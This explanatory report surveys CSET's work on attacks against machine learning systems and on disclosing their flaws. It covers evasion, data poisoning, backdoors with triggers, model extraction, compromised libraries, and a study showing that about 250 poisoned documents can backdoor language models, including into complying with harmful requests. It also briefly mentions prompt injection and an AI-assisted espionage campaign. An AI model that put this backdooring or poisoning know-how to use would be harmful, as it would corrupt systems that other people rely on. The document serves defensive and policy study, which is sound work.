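# CSET's research on machine learning vulnerabilities and their disclosure

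## How can a machine learning system be attacked, and what did "Hacking AI" conclude?

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from patterns in data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Such systems filter spam, recognise faces, steer cars and answer questions. They can also fail in ways that conventional software does not, and an attacker who understands these failures can cause them deliberately. A machine learning vulnerability is a weakness in a system built on a trained model that lets someone cause it to make mistakes, leak information or stop working.

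Georgetown University set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security and to advise policymakers. Its CyberAI project works where artificial intelligence and cybersecurity meet. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow in the project, wrote or co-wrote the four CSET reports that deal most directly with attacks on machine learning:

- Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer on the attacks, published in December of that year
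- "Poison in the Well" (2021), also by Lohn alone, on shared datasets, models and software
- "Securing AI" (2022), with Wyatt Hoffman, on whether these flaws can be handled like ordinary software flaws
- "Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity" (2023), a workshop report with Stanford whose first author is Micah Musser

### From training data to a decision

Every machine learning system is built around a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A model may have a handful of parameters or hundreds of billions. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the patterns in a body of data. This process doesn't separate the patterns the developer wants from the rest, so the model also learns human prejudices and planted falsehoods in the data. The developer then builds the model into a deployed system, which takes in data from the world and turns the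 model's output into a decision and an action. In a self-driving car, one model may analyse video and another the laser or radar signal, while a third combines the two. A human driver may still override the whole system.

Security specialists classify harms by whether they affect integrity, confidentiality or availability, and Lohn applies the same categories to machine learning. An integrity attack causes the model to make mistakes. A confidentiality attack uses the model's outputs to copy the model or learn about its training data. An availability attack slows or stops the system. As of 2020, researchers had given availability attacks the least attention, and the primer mentions them only briefly.

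The most common integrity attack is evasion, in which the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output. Even a well-trained model has a nearly endless supply of small imperfections to exploit. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Lohn imagines a military supplier whose software learns from past orders how many parts to ship each month. An adversary alters the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, only half the usual oil for tanks goes to Syria the next month. The adversary can then cause an oil shortage by ordering screws. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present, is called a backdoor. Attackers can also poison data without breaking into a system. Someone who plans to release malware can first circulate harmless code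 that resembles it, and an antivirus program that learns from this code may come to treat both as safe. Public datasets and pretrained models, which many developers share, give attackers even more opportunity.

Attackers can carry out confidentiality attacks just by observing a model's inputs and outputs. In model extraction, the attacker records enough input-output pairs to build a close copy of the model. A few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough. The copy is valuable in itself, and the attacker can also practise other attacks on it. Membership inference exploits the fact that models tend to be overconfident about examples from their training data. If a diagnostic model is noticeably more confident about John Doe than about Jane Doe, whose symptoms are similar, then John's medical record was probably in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs what the model associates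 with a label. With a face recognition system, the attacker starts from a random image and keeps any small changes that make the model more likely to answer with the target's name, until a face emerges.

Prompt injection, an attack on language models, emerged after "Hacking AI" was published. An attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them.

### The Healy Hall demonstration

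To show how little an evasion attack requires, Lohn altered a photograph of Georgetown University's Healy Hall to fool MobileNetV2, a common image classifier. The model scored the original as 85.8% "castle", 3.17% "palace" and 2.4% "monastery", which is reasonable for a model with no label for universities. It scored the altered photograph, which looks identical to the human eye, as 99.9% "triceratops".

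The method was projected gradient descent. Training involves calculating how the model's error would change if each parameter moved a little. The attack keeps the parameters fixed and instead calculates how to change each pixel to make "triceratops" more likely. It changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, limits each pixel's total change to a fixed maximum, and repeats. Lohn produced many versions in one afternoon on a free online processor. None took more than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second, because the attack skips training, the computationally intensive part of machine learning.

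Lohn's demonstration, though, relied on an exact copy of the model under attack, which he compares to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. The doctored picture also has a good chance of fooling classifiers the attacker has never seen, but making them label it "triceratops" is much harder. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites tests under realistic conditions in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for attackers with full knowledge. The demonstration is therefore close to the best case for the attacker, although a one-in-three success rate may still be enough for someone who can retry freely.

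Why are image classifiers so exposed? Part of the answer, according to Lohn, is that every pixel is an input, so the attacker has a great many things to change. A linear model makes the arithmetic visible. (This is an illustration with invented weights, and MobileNetV2 is not linear.) Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may move every input by at most e moves each in its worst direction, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The contributions all add, and the score shifts by

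e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and e = 0.01, which is one hundredth of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in the standard linear classifier, that shift multiplies the odds by more than three million. With ten inputs, the same attack shifts the score by a negligible 0.001. Random noise of the same size shifts the large picture's score by only around 0.04, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A model can therefore work well for years with a grainy camera and still fail when an attacker makes changes no bigger than the grain.

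Small models are also vulnerable. Lohn points out that if only five people are in the training data, each of them has a large effect on the parameters, which makes confidentiality attacks easier.

### The four findings

Lohn concludes that using machine learning means accepting new risks. Many of the attacks need little or no access to the victim's network, so the defender has fewer chances to notice them. Conventional software has vulnerabilities too, so these risks are not a reason to avoid machine learning. Their importance depends on who would want to attack the system, since well-funded enemies have a reason to attack a targeting system but few people have a reason to corrupt a film recommender.

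"Hacking AI" also finds that new defences may help only for a short time, and Lohn compares the contest to a game of Whack-a-Mole. Finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model, and most defences are narrow. One that works against attackers who limit the average change per pixel may fail against attackers who limit the largest change. Some defences that look promising on low-resolution handwritten digits do not work for models that recognise cars and animals in sharp photographs. A defence against one attack can also make another easier. Freezing a model prevents further poisoning but gives evasion attacks a fixed target. Privacy is the exception, because differential privacy, a technique that adds randomness, mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single person in the training data. However, it reduces performance somewhat and does not hide traits that a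 whole group shares. Lohn likened repairing the other vulnerabilities to fixing flaws in hardware, which raises the question of whether they can be patched at all.

Lohn advises restraint in attacking other countries' AI systems. He grants that it would be useful for the United States to make an enemy weapon misidentify its targets or to steal an adversary's models. But the country is among those best placed to gain from AI, and so has the most to lose if attacks on it become normal. Restraint might also help the government recruit AI researchers. Lohn does not expect adversaries to follow the example, so the benefits depend largely on what other governments and a few thousand specialists think of American conduct. This is the least secure of the four findings because he offers no evidence about what either group thinks.

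"Hacking AI" also concluded that if the model cannot be made safe, robustness has to come from system-level defence, which is protection built into the design around the model, such as a second sensor or a human check.

### The stop sign

The standard example is a sticker on a stop sign that makes a car's vision model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Lohn accepts that this attack is possible and easy, but points out that it hurts someone only if the car also acts on the misreading and drives into a junction with traffic in it. In a well-designed car, the sticker still fools the vision model every time but no longer causes a crash, because the car has other reasons to stop. It may know that junctions usually have stop signs, its laser may detect an obstacle, the cars around it may be braking, or it may have a rule against crossing a blind junction at speed.

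Redundant checks give more protection when they fail independently. Suppose the sticker works nine times in ten, and three other checks each miss the danger one time in ten. If the misses are unrelated, all four fail together in about nine cases out of 10,000. If all three checks rely on the camera image that the attacker has learned to manipulate, the figure could be far closer to nine in ten. Lohn notes that doctored pictures can fool several classifiers at once, so the cheapest form of redundancy, a second camera running a similar model, may add little protection. A laser sensor is a better addition because its readings don't depend on what is printed on a sticker.

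Human checks are similarly limited, because they work best when the reviewer can see the image. Anyone who looks at the altered photograph of Healy Hall sees a building and knows that the label "triceratops" is wrong. An analyst who receives only the labels, thousands an hour, can't compare them with the images.

### Is design enough?

Raff and colleagues, writing three years later, go further than Lohn by advising most companies against building robust models straight away, because changes to the surrounding process can often reduce the risk more cheaply. They still recommend including robustness in a company's long-term plan, since attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in if the company improves only its ordinary security. Robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on normal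 inputs.

Their cost model for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and that a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, the robust model breaks even when the accuracy it gives up equals the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is right 95% of the time and faces attacks in 1% of cases, that is 0.95 of a percentage point. A robust version must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, not counting the cost of training it.

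This result depends mostly on the assumption that an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same, as the three authors recognise. A borrower who got a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster has already moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even loss in the same formula rises from about one percentage point to about 48. An organisation facing that ratio should accept almost any robust model.

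Raff and colleagues name three exceptions: governments and their suppliers, banks and other rich targets, and companies whose models go into other people's products. Lohn wrote for the first group. He disagrees with Raff and colleagues less than the two titles suggest, since he too expects protection to come mainly from design, and he doubts that robust models of any quality can be bought.

The case studies in the 2023 survey offer some support for system-level defence. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government facial recognition check and collected $77 million on false invoices. Requiring in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have prevented most of this fraud without changing the model. Other simple measures on the list include requiring a credit card before granting access, retraining the model every quarter so that a carefully built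 attack stops working, and having people relabel a random sample of the model's decisions.

Changing the design of the system around a model works best when attackers cannot get a copy of the system to take apart. Researchers took apart Cylance, an antivirus product, and found the list of features it used to recognise safe programs. When they pasted those features into malware, the product passed it as harmless. Raff and colleagues see almost no remedy in this case except a more robust model, because every customer has a copy of the product. The same holds for any model inside equipment that an enemy can capture, such as the crashed drone mentioned earlier.

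The survey's low estimates of how often attacks occur are also outdated. None of its eight cases involves prompt injection, which attackers can use without a copy of the model or any mathematics.

### Layers against attackers who learn

System-level defence is a special case of an older idea, described in *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019). Lohn assumes that no cyber defence is perfect, so defenders stack many of them. A "blockade" aims to have at least one layer hold. A "delay" can work even if every layer would eventually fall, as long as the defender finds the intruder first.

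Lohn questioned this strategy in a December 2025 op-ed in *The National Interest*, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*. According to CSET's notice of the op-ed, the deeper threat is that defence in depth breaks down against attackers who adapt and operate at large scale. The attack in the title was an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. In Anthropic's account, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI as Cyberattacker*, a group the company believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attempt break-ins at roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number. The group used AI to attack ordinary networks rather than attacking a model, but the campaign is still relevant to the stop sign because both defences depend on at least one layer stopping the attacker.

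Lohn's own mathematics looks more hopeful than the op-ed. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, which came out eight months before it, gives the chance of at least one breach in a blockade as

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ,

where p is the chance that a single defence fails, n the number of defences and N the number of independent attacks. Ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attacks at one in a thousand. To hold that level against a million attacks, the formula asks for only 25. Attacks have to multiply to cancel what defenders gain by adding.

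He also models attackers who learn, so that a defence once broken stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices. In his example, there are 15 defences, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. An attacker has to make about 285 failed attempts without being detected, and the odds of that are about one in 2.2 million. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance of any breach stays below 5%. Doubling the number of defences, their difficulty or the detection rate cuts that chance to around one in a hundred million. Lohn (2026) reissued the paper under the same title in May with the same equations and example, so the op-ed was evidently not a retraction.

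The exponent can also work in the attacker's favor. If the detection rate is halved to 2.5%, with everything else unchanged, one attacker's chance of success rises to about one in 1,400, which means about 70 breaches among 100,000 attackers. One way to reconcile the op-ed with the model is that layers can withstand a huge number of attackers but only a modest improvement in how quickly each attacker learns or how well it hides. The model also assumes that each detection lets the defender repair everything that was broken, and that attackers do not share what they find, though a single operator running thousands of AI agents has little reason to keep them from sharing.

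Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, announced that April, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. It also chained several together, which is how an intruder gets through successive layers of defence. The paper nevertheless calls fears of autonomous attack misplaced and says the urgent problem is that familiar methods are getting faster. In September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported experts' view that familiar security controls and policy choices can largely contain the danger. Many organisations, however, do not have those defences in place. In an op-ed for the news site CyberScoop, Jessica Ji and Lohn ask leaders to measure their exposure, test how systems perform under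 attack and shorten recovery times, advice that assumes some attacks will succeed.

A layered defence for a machine learning system needs to record attacks as well as block them. If an attacker's sticker makes a car misread a stop sign, and the car overrules the misreading without recording it, the car avoids one accident but the attacker remains free to try a better sticker.

### Lohn's testimony to Congress

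In December 2020 Lohn expected attacks on machine learning to become common, but he was more guarded when he addressed a Senate subcommittee on 3 May 2022. He said it was unclear how susceptible these systems were outside the laboratory, where few direct attacks had been openly reported. He added that he had no access to classified or private corporate information, so the public record might be missing some. He expected adversaries to attack AI systems as soon as the systems proved their value on the battlefield. His examples were altered images that hide part of an invading force or steer autonomous drones towards the wrong targets, and digital decoys that overwhelm human operators.

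Seven weeks later, on 22 June, Lohn gave a House subcommittee an example closer to everyday security. Some defenders use machine learning to tell harmful network traffic from harmless traffic, and a clever attacker can alter the data stream to fool the detector. The detector is one of the layers in defence in depth, and an evasion attack lowers its detection rate, which determines whether the other layers have time to work.

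## What happens when shared data, models and code are corrupted?

The attacks described so far target a single system, such as one car or one company's network. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) considers attacks on the parts that many systems share. Machine learning developers usually download datasets, pretrained models and libraries (collections of ready-made code) made by others. These shared parts form the machine learning supply chain. In 2016 Google's engineers found that they could cut the code of Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500 and get better translations. But the 500 lines rely on TensorFlow, a library of 2.5 million lines, and on stores of data and trained models. No developer can check all of that, and one bad component can affect every product that uses it.

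Lohn's precedents come from ordinary software. Intruders at Juniper Networks, a firewall maker, added a secret password to its code. The password looked like a programmer's debugging note, and nobody noticed it for two years. The volunteer who ran Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, got tired of the work and handed it to another volunteer, who promptly added code to steal Bitcoin. In a simpler attack called typosquatting, the attacker uploads a malicious library under a name similar to that of a popular one and waits for people to mistype. Lohn counts at least 40 cases between 2017 and 2020 on PyPI, the Python Package Index, which distributes code for the main programming language of machine learning. In 2016 an undergraduate used typosquatting to reach 23 US government accounts and two military ones.

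### Datasets and pretrained models

The crudest way to poison a dataset is to swap labels, for instance by marking a fighter jet as a passenger jet, but anyone who looks at the picture can spot the error. In the "poison frogs" study, which Lohn describes, researchers kept the labels correct and made tiny changes to pictures of frogs. The model trained on them then mistook planes for frogs. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers that summarises its features, and it sorts pictures by those numbers. The altered pictures still looked like frogs to people, so a reviewer who compared every label with its picture would find nothing wrong. But the numbers for these pictures resembled those for a plane, so as the network learned to classify them as frogs, it learned to classify the plane as a frog too.

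A pretrained model is harder to check, because it often comes without its training data. Lohn describes a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. Researchers planted a backdoor in it so that the letter combinations "cf" and "bb" controlled the verdict. The backdoor could survive retraining on new data, which is how most developers adapt a downloaded model to their own task. This is probably because ordinary text rarely contains "cf" as a word, so retraining has little effect on how the model responds to it. Tests on ordinary text are likely to miss the backdoor for the same reason. Testers could try all 676 two-letter triggers, but there are more than 141 trillion with ten letters.

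### Libraries and file fingerprints

A developer can at least check that a file has not changed on its way from the supplier by checking its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. Lohn found that machine learning libraries generally skipped this check when they downloaded data and models, or used MD5, a method that researchers had broken 15 years earlier. An attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same MD5 hash, but can't easily match the hash of a file that somebody else made, so the weakness mainly helps a dishonest supplier. Skipping the check is worse because anyone who can tamper with the download can then change the file without being detected.

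The libraries also have ordinary bugs. TensorFlow's security page listed six vulnerabilities from 2018, two from 2019 and 34 from 2020. Part of that increase may be because more people were looking for them. In 2019 researchers found a flaw in NumPy, a mathematical library, that let attackers run any code they liked. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and TensorFlow and most of its competitors depend on NumPy.

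### The downscaling attack

Another flaw affects pictures before they reach the model. The image classifier Inception takes only pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so software has to shrink anything larger. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), by Qixue Xiao and colleagues, described how to craft a picture that turns into a different one when shrunk. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), Lohn measured how well the attack works and showed how to stop it.

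If software shrinks a picture from 2,990 by 2,990 pixels to 299 by 299 by keeping one pixel from every block of 100, the model sees only 1% of the original pixels. An attacker can replace those with a second picture and leave the other 99% unchanged, so that people still see the original. TensorFlow's default method blends four neighbouring pixels into each new one, so the attacker has to change 4% of the pixels. That share is smaller for larger originals. Lohn hid a shark in a photograph of a sloth that measured 3,744 by 6,660 pixels, where the share is about 1.4%.

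"Poison in the Well" demonstrates the same attack with a picture of Georgetown's campus that becomes a triceratops when shrunk. The result looks like the Healy Hall demonstration, but here the model classifies its input correctly, because the shrunken picture it receives is of a triceratops. The attacker needs to know the shrinking method and the input size, but not the model's parameters.

Lohn tested the attack on 1,000 pictures, each with another hidden inside it. Inception's top prediction was correct for 87% of the clean pictures. On the doctored ones, it matched the visible picture 0.2% of the time and the hidden one 87% of the time. The attack works only on models with the input size it was made for. VGG16, a classifier that takes 224 by 224 pixels, practically never identified the hidden picture, although its accuracy on the visible pictures fell from 71% to 34%.

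The defence is antialiasing, which blends many nearby pixels into each new one. If all 100 pixels in a block counted equally, the four planted ones would supply only 4% of the result. With antialiasing on, Inception identified the visible picture 82% of the time and the hidden one 0.3%. Antialiasing lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about two percentage points, and it can make shrinking large images take orders of magnitude longer. In 2020 TensorFlow and OpenCV, another popular library, still left it off by default. A backdoor is harder to fix than this flaw because it is in the model's learned parameters rather than in ordinary code.

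### How good was the evidence in 2021?

The argument of "Poison in the Well" has a gap, because the real incidents it describes happened to ordinary software, while the attacks on datasets and models came from researchers, some of them funded by the US government. The library flaws were also real, but Lohn cites no case of an attacker using one against a machine learning system. He admits that it was hard to know how serious the risks were, saying only that they were likely to be significant.

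One of his tables is also misleading. It gives PyPI downloads on 7 March 2021 to show how many developers rely on a few libraries, with TensorFlow at 71,505 a day and its main rival, PyTorch, at 379. But the package that PyPI lists as "pytorch" is a 689-byte placeholder that directs people to the real one, "torch". The placeholder was already there when Lohn counted, as its last release was in about 2019, according to ecosyste.ms' *pytorch*, an entry in a catalogue of software packages. The real package had 57.1 million downloads in 30 days in spring 2026, according to PyPI Stats' *torch*.

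The table's entry for "sklearn" has a similar problem. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used library, kept that name on PyPI so that no attacker could take it. Installing it worked for a time, as Estève (2022) recalls in *Deprecation of the 'sklearn' PyPI package starts December 1st*, so its downloads reflect some real use. In October 2022, sklearn had about a fifth as many downloads as scikit-learn. If the ratio was the same in March 2021, scikit-learn had about eight million downloads a month, compared with the 1.6 million the table lists for sklearn.

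The mistake doesn't weaken Lohn's argument, because the true figures show even heavier reliance on a few libraries. It also gives him another example, since people and automated tools requested "pytorch" 15,798 times in a month and were safe only because no typosquatter owned the name.

### The ten recommendations

Lohn addresses his recommendations to the US government. Five are meant to help it understand the risk:

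- Fund research to find new attacks before adversaries do.
- Place people who know the machine learning supply chain in the White House, the intelligence agencies and the offices that buy for the military.
- Track who makes and distributes datasets, models and libraries.
- List the components that critical systems use most. This would be easier if each project kept a software bill of materials, an inventory of its parts, that included data and models.
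- Keep a repository of known-good versions, or at least a list of their fingerprints.

The other five are meant to reduce it:

- Run competitions to detect tampering. The only one Lohn found for pretrained models was TrojAI, from the intelligence research agency IARPA, and it used only the simplest image models.
- Add AI specialists to government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses.
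- Pay for the dull work of cleaning up shared code, data and models.
- Start international talks on which shared resources are off-limits, beginning with those for self-driving cars, where sabotage would mostly endanger civilians.
- Keep the United States dominant in making and hosting these resources, partly by not driving rivals off American platforms.

China began building alternatives to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, after American sanctions restricted access to it in some countries. Keeping everyone on one platform avoids a split but also keeps possible saboteurs among the contributors. Lohn judges the split to be the greater danger and compares it to the American loss of dominance in chip manufacturing.

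On 11 May 2022, Lohn took a shorter list of recommendations, without the international talks, to two subcommittees of the House science committee. *Securing the Digital Commons* (Lohn, 2022) asks Congress to support trusted versions of AI resources, fund audits and cleanup, request a prioritised list of the government's AI systems and their components, and add AI experts to the teams that attack and defend its networks. Lohn told the members that there was no good way to know whether a downloaded model had a backdoor.

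### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

"Poison in the Well" warned that changing even a few data points could be enough to corrupt a model. This was doubtful for large language models, because earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. One study assumed 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

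Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

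A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their data, but the extra clean text didn't weaken the attack. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

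An attacker could probably get 250 documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a typical training dataset. That is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter models.

Still, the backdoor in the main experiment was only a nuisance, and the experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to make a much larger model write insecure code. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, so backdoors won't necessarily persist in the way Lohn described in 2021.

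Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. This argument is reasonable for the company that trains a model, but much weaker for Lohn's developers, who downloaded the model without its data.

### Compromised libraries in 2026

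Attacks on shared code already happen outside the laboratory. In March 2026 attackers hijacked LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an exploited copy of Trivy, a security scanner, which exposed a token that allowed uploads. The attackers used it to publish versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. PyPI received the first warning after 1 hour 19 minutes and quarantined the files after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then they had been downloaded over 119,000 times. Stolen keys can also give attackers access to other libraries, even unrelated ones, so this kind of attack can spread beyond the products that share one bad component, which is the case Lohn describes.

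*Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, reports that two releases of a library for training models contained code for stealing credentials. Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that in November attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's library within about half an hour.

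LiteLLM was compromised again in October. After the March attack, its maintainers had adopted Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived upload tokens with ones that soon expire. But Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the malicious packages, and short-lived upload tokens do little to stop someone who can act as the maintainer. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware this time used Python startup hooks, which can run whenever Python starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM.

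These attacks confirm Lohn's warning about libraries. However, the attackers were all trying to steal credentials, and concern about poisoned datasets and backdoored models is still based mainly on experiments.

PyPI recommends that developers use lock files, which record the exact version and fingerprint of each library, much like Lohn's list of known-good versions. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March had no fixed version and fetched the latest one. A fingerprint can't show that a new release is safe, because a malicious release also has a valid fingerprint. PyPI therefore also suggests a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores releases less than, for example, three days old. That would have kept out the March release, but it can delay urgent security fixes unless developers exempt them.

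A cooldown also works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime, and PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. Outside researchers do much of the scanning. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project backed by technology companies, supports the positions of the two security specialists who handled the March attack. Lohn had asked Congress to fund this kind of work.

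## Why can flaws in machine learning not be disclosed and patched like ordinary software flaws?

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can follow an established procedure for reporting it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into six steps:

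1. Discovery: a researcher finds the flaw.
2. Reporting: the researcher tells the vendor or, if necessary, a third-party coordinator.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the vendor checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch, and the researcher confirms that it works.
5. Public awareness: the parties publish the flaw together with its remedy.
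6. Deployment: users apply the remedy to their own systems.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), publication comes late because attackers read the announcements too. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if users have no way to reduce the risk. A patch gives users a way to do so. It is usually a small change to the code, every user gets the same file, and a security team can tell from version numbers which machines still need it.

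This procedure works for ordinary bugs in machine learning software, such as the NumPy flaw described earlier, but flaws in what a model has learned are harder to handle. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes four differences between these flaws and ordinary bugs, each with exceptions.

### Patches are partial and costly

A trained model rarely contains a faulty line that a programmer can correct. Lohn and Hoffman's main example is the winning entry in a competition to defend image classifiers. They report that accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, training required more than a billion images, and attacks still worked more than half the time.

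*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reported the original results, which are slightly more favourable to the defence. The team used adversarial training, running a 30-step attack on the model for each training picture and training it only on the altered versions. They also added filters inside the network to suppress the disturbance that altered pictures cause there. The drop from 79% to 62% was measured in a comparison model without the filters. With them, accuracy on normal pictures fell from 79.1% to 65.3%.

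The competition entry got 50.6% of pictures right against 48 attackers. A picture counted only if the model got every attacker's version of it right. The model therefore failed slightly less than half the time, but a 100-step attack by someone who knew its parameters succeeded about 60% of the time. The "billion images" must include intermediate versions, because 110 passes through 1.28 million pictures make only about 141 million.

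This was still a big improvement on the previous year's winner, which got 0.04% right under the same rule against just five attackers. Whether the defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. The model with filters is 13.8 percentage points less accurate on normal pictures and gets 45.5% right under a 100-step attack. If such attacks always fool an ordinary model, and all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worth using only when more than about 23% of pictures are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

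Lohn and Hoffman's other example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. OpenAI found a bug but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) writes that initially training a model now costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but updating an existing one is relatively cheap. Most fixes today therefore probably cost less than full retraining.

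Robustness reduces accuracy because it can require a model to ignore useful clues. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stand in snow. An attacker can fool it by adding a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky. The developer can train the model to ignore snow, but it then makes more mistakes on normal pictures because snow was a useful clue.

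Hoffman also imagines a developer choosing between two self-driving cars. One crashes once every million miles, and the other, which is harder to fool, crashes once every 100,000. The second car has nine more ordinary crashes per million miles, so it is safer only if it prevents more than nine crashes caused by attacks over that distance. In cyber defence, both sides of the trade-off involve attackers, because training a detector to catch disguised malware traffic may make it worse at catching undisguised malware traffic.

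The trade-off may not be permanent, since researchers are developing forms of adversarial training that reduce accuracy less. Defenders can also choose which weakness to accept. Microsoft's antivirus service uses three models that learn only the signs of a malicious file, so an attacker can't hide malware from them by adding harmless-looking features. Such models are less accurate overall, and other disguises may still work. New defences also need sceptical testing. In February 2020, researchers reported defeating 13 of them, although each had already been tested against repeated attacks.

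Fixes for flaws outside machine learning can also be imperfect and have drawbacks. The fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer hardware, took a long time to arrive and made computers slower.

### Some systems stay vulnerable

Vendors sometimes know about a flaw and leave it in place. There may be no complete fix, or the fix may be too expensive or reduce accuracy too much. In Lohn and Hoffman's example, a model trained to resist attempts to hide a tank may become easier to trick into seeing tanks that are not there, so a user may be right to refuse the patch.

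They compare these models to software that the vendor no longer supports. When the WannaCry malware spread in 2017, Britain's National Health Service was particularly exposed because it relied on old Windows XP machines that, they write, had no available patch. But a security executive in SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* points out that the malware spread two months after the original patch came out, so owners of supported machines had had time to install it.

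A vendor can also decide to patch old software that it has stopped supporting. *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Weaver, 2019) recounts that in 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told Microsoft about a serious flaw called BlueKeep, and Microsoft patched it even in Windows XP. Microsoft knew how to fix XP and only had to decide that the work was worthwhile, but for many flaws in trained models, nobody knows how to write a complete fix.

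British policy shows why this matters for disclosure. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency, which in November 2018 published its procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. The NCSC's technical director at the time, Ian Levy, said that the default was to report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. Bailiwick Express' *GCHQ reveals process behind shielding software flaws* lists four possible reasons for secrecy:

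- There is no way to fix the flaw.
- The vendor no longer supports the product.
- The product's design is so poor that it can never be secure.
- GCHQ has an overriding intelligence need that it can't meet in any other way.

GCHQ argued that fixing a single flaw in inherently vulnerable software brings no security benefit. Its procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws is still in use, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has had a statutory duty to oversee it since December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

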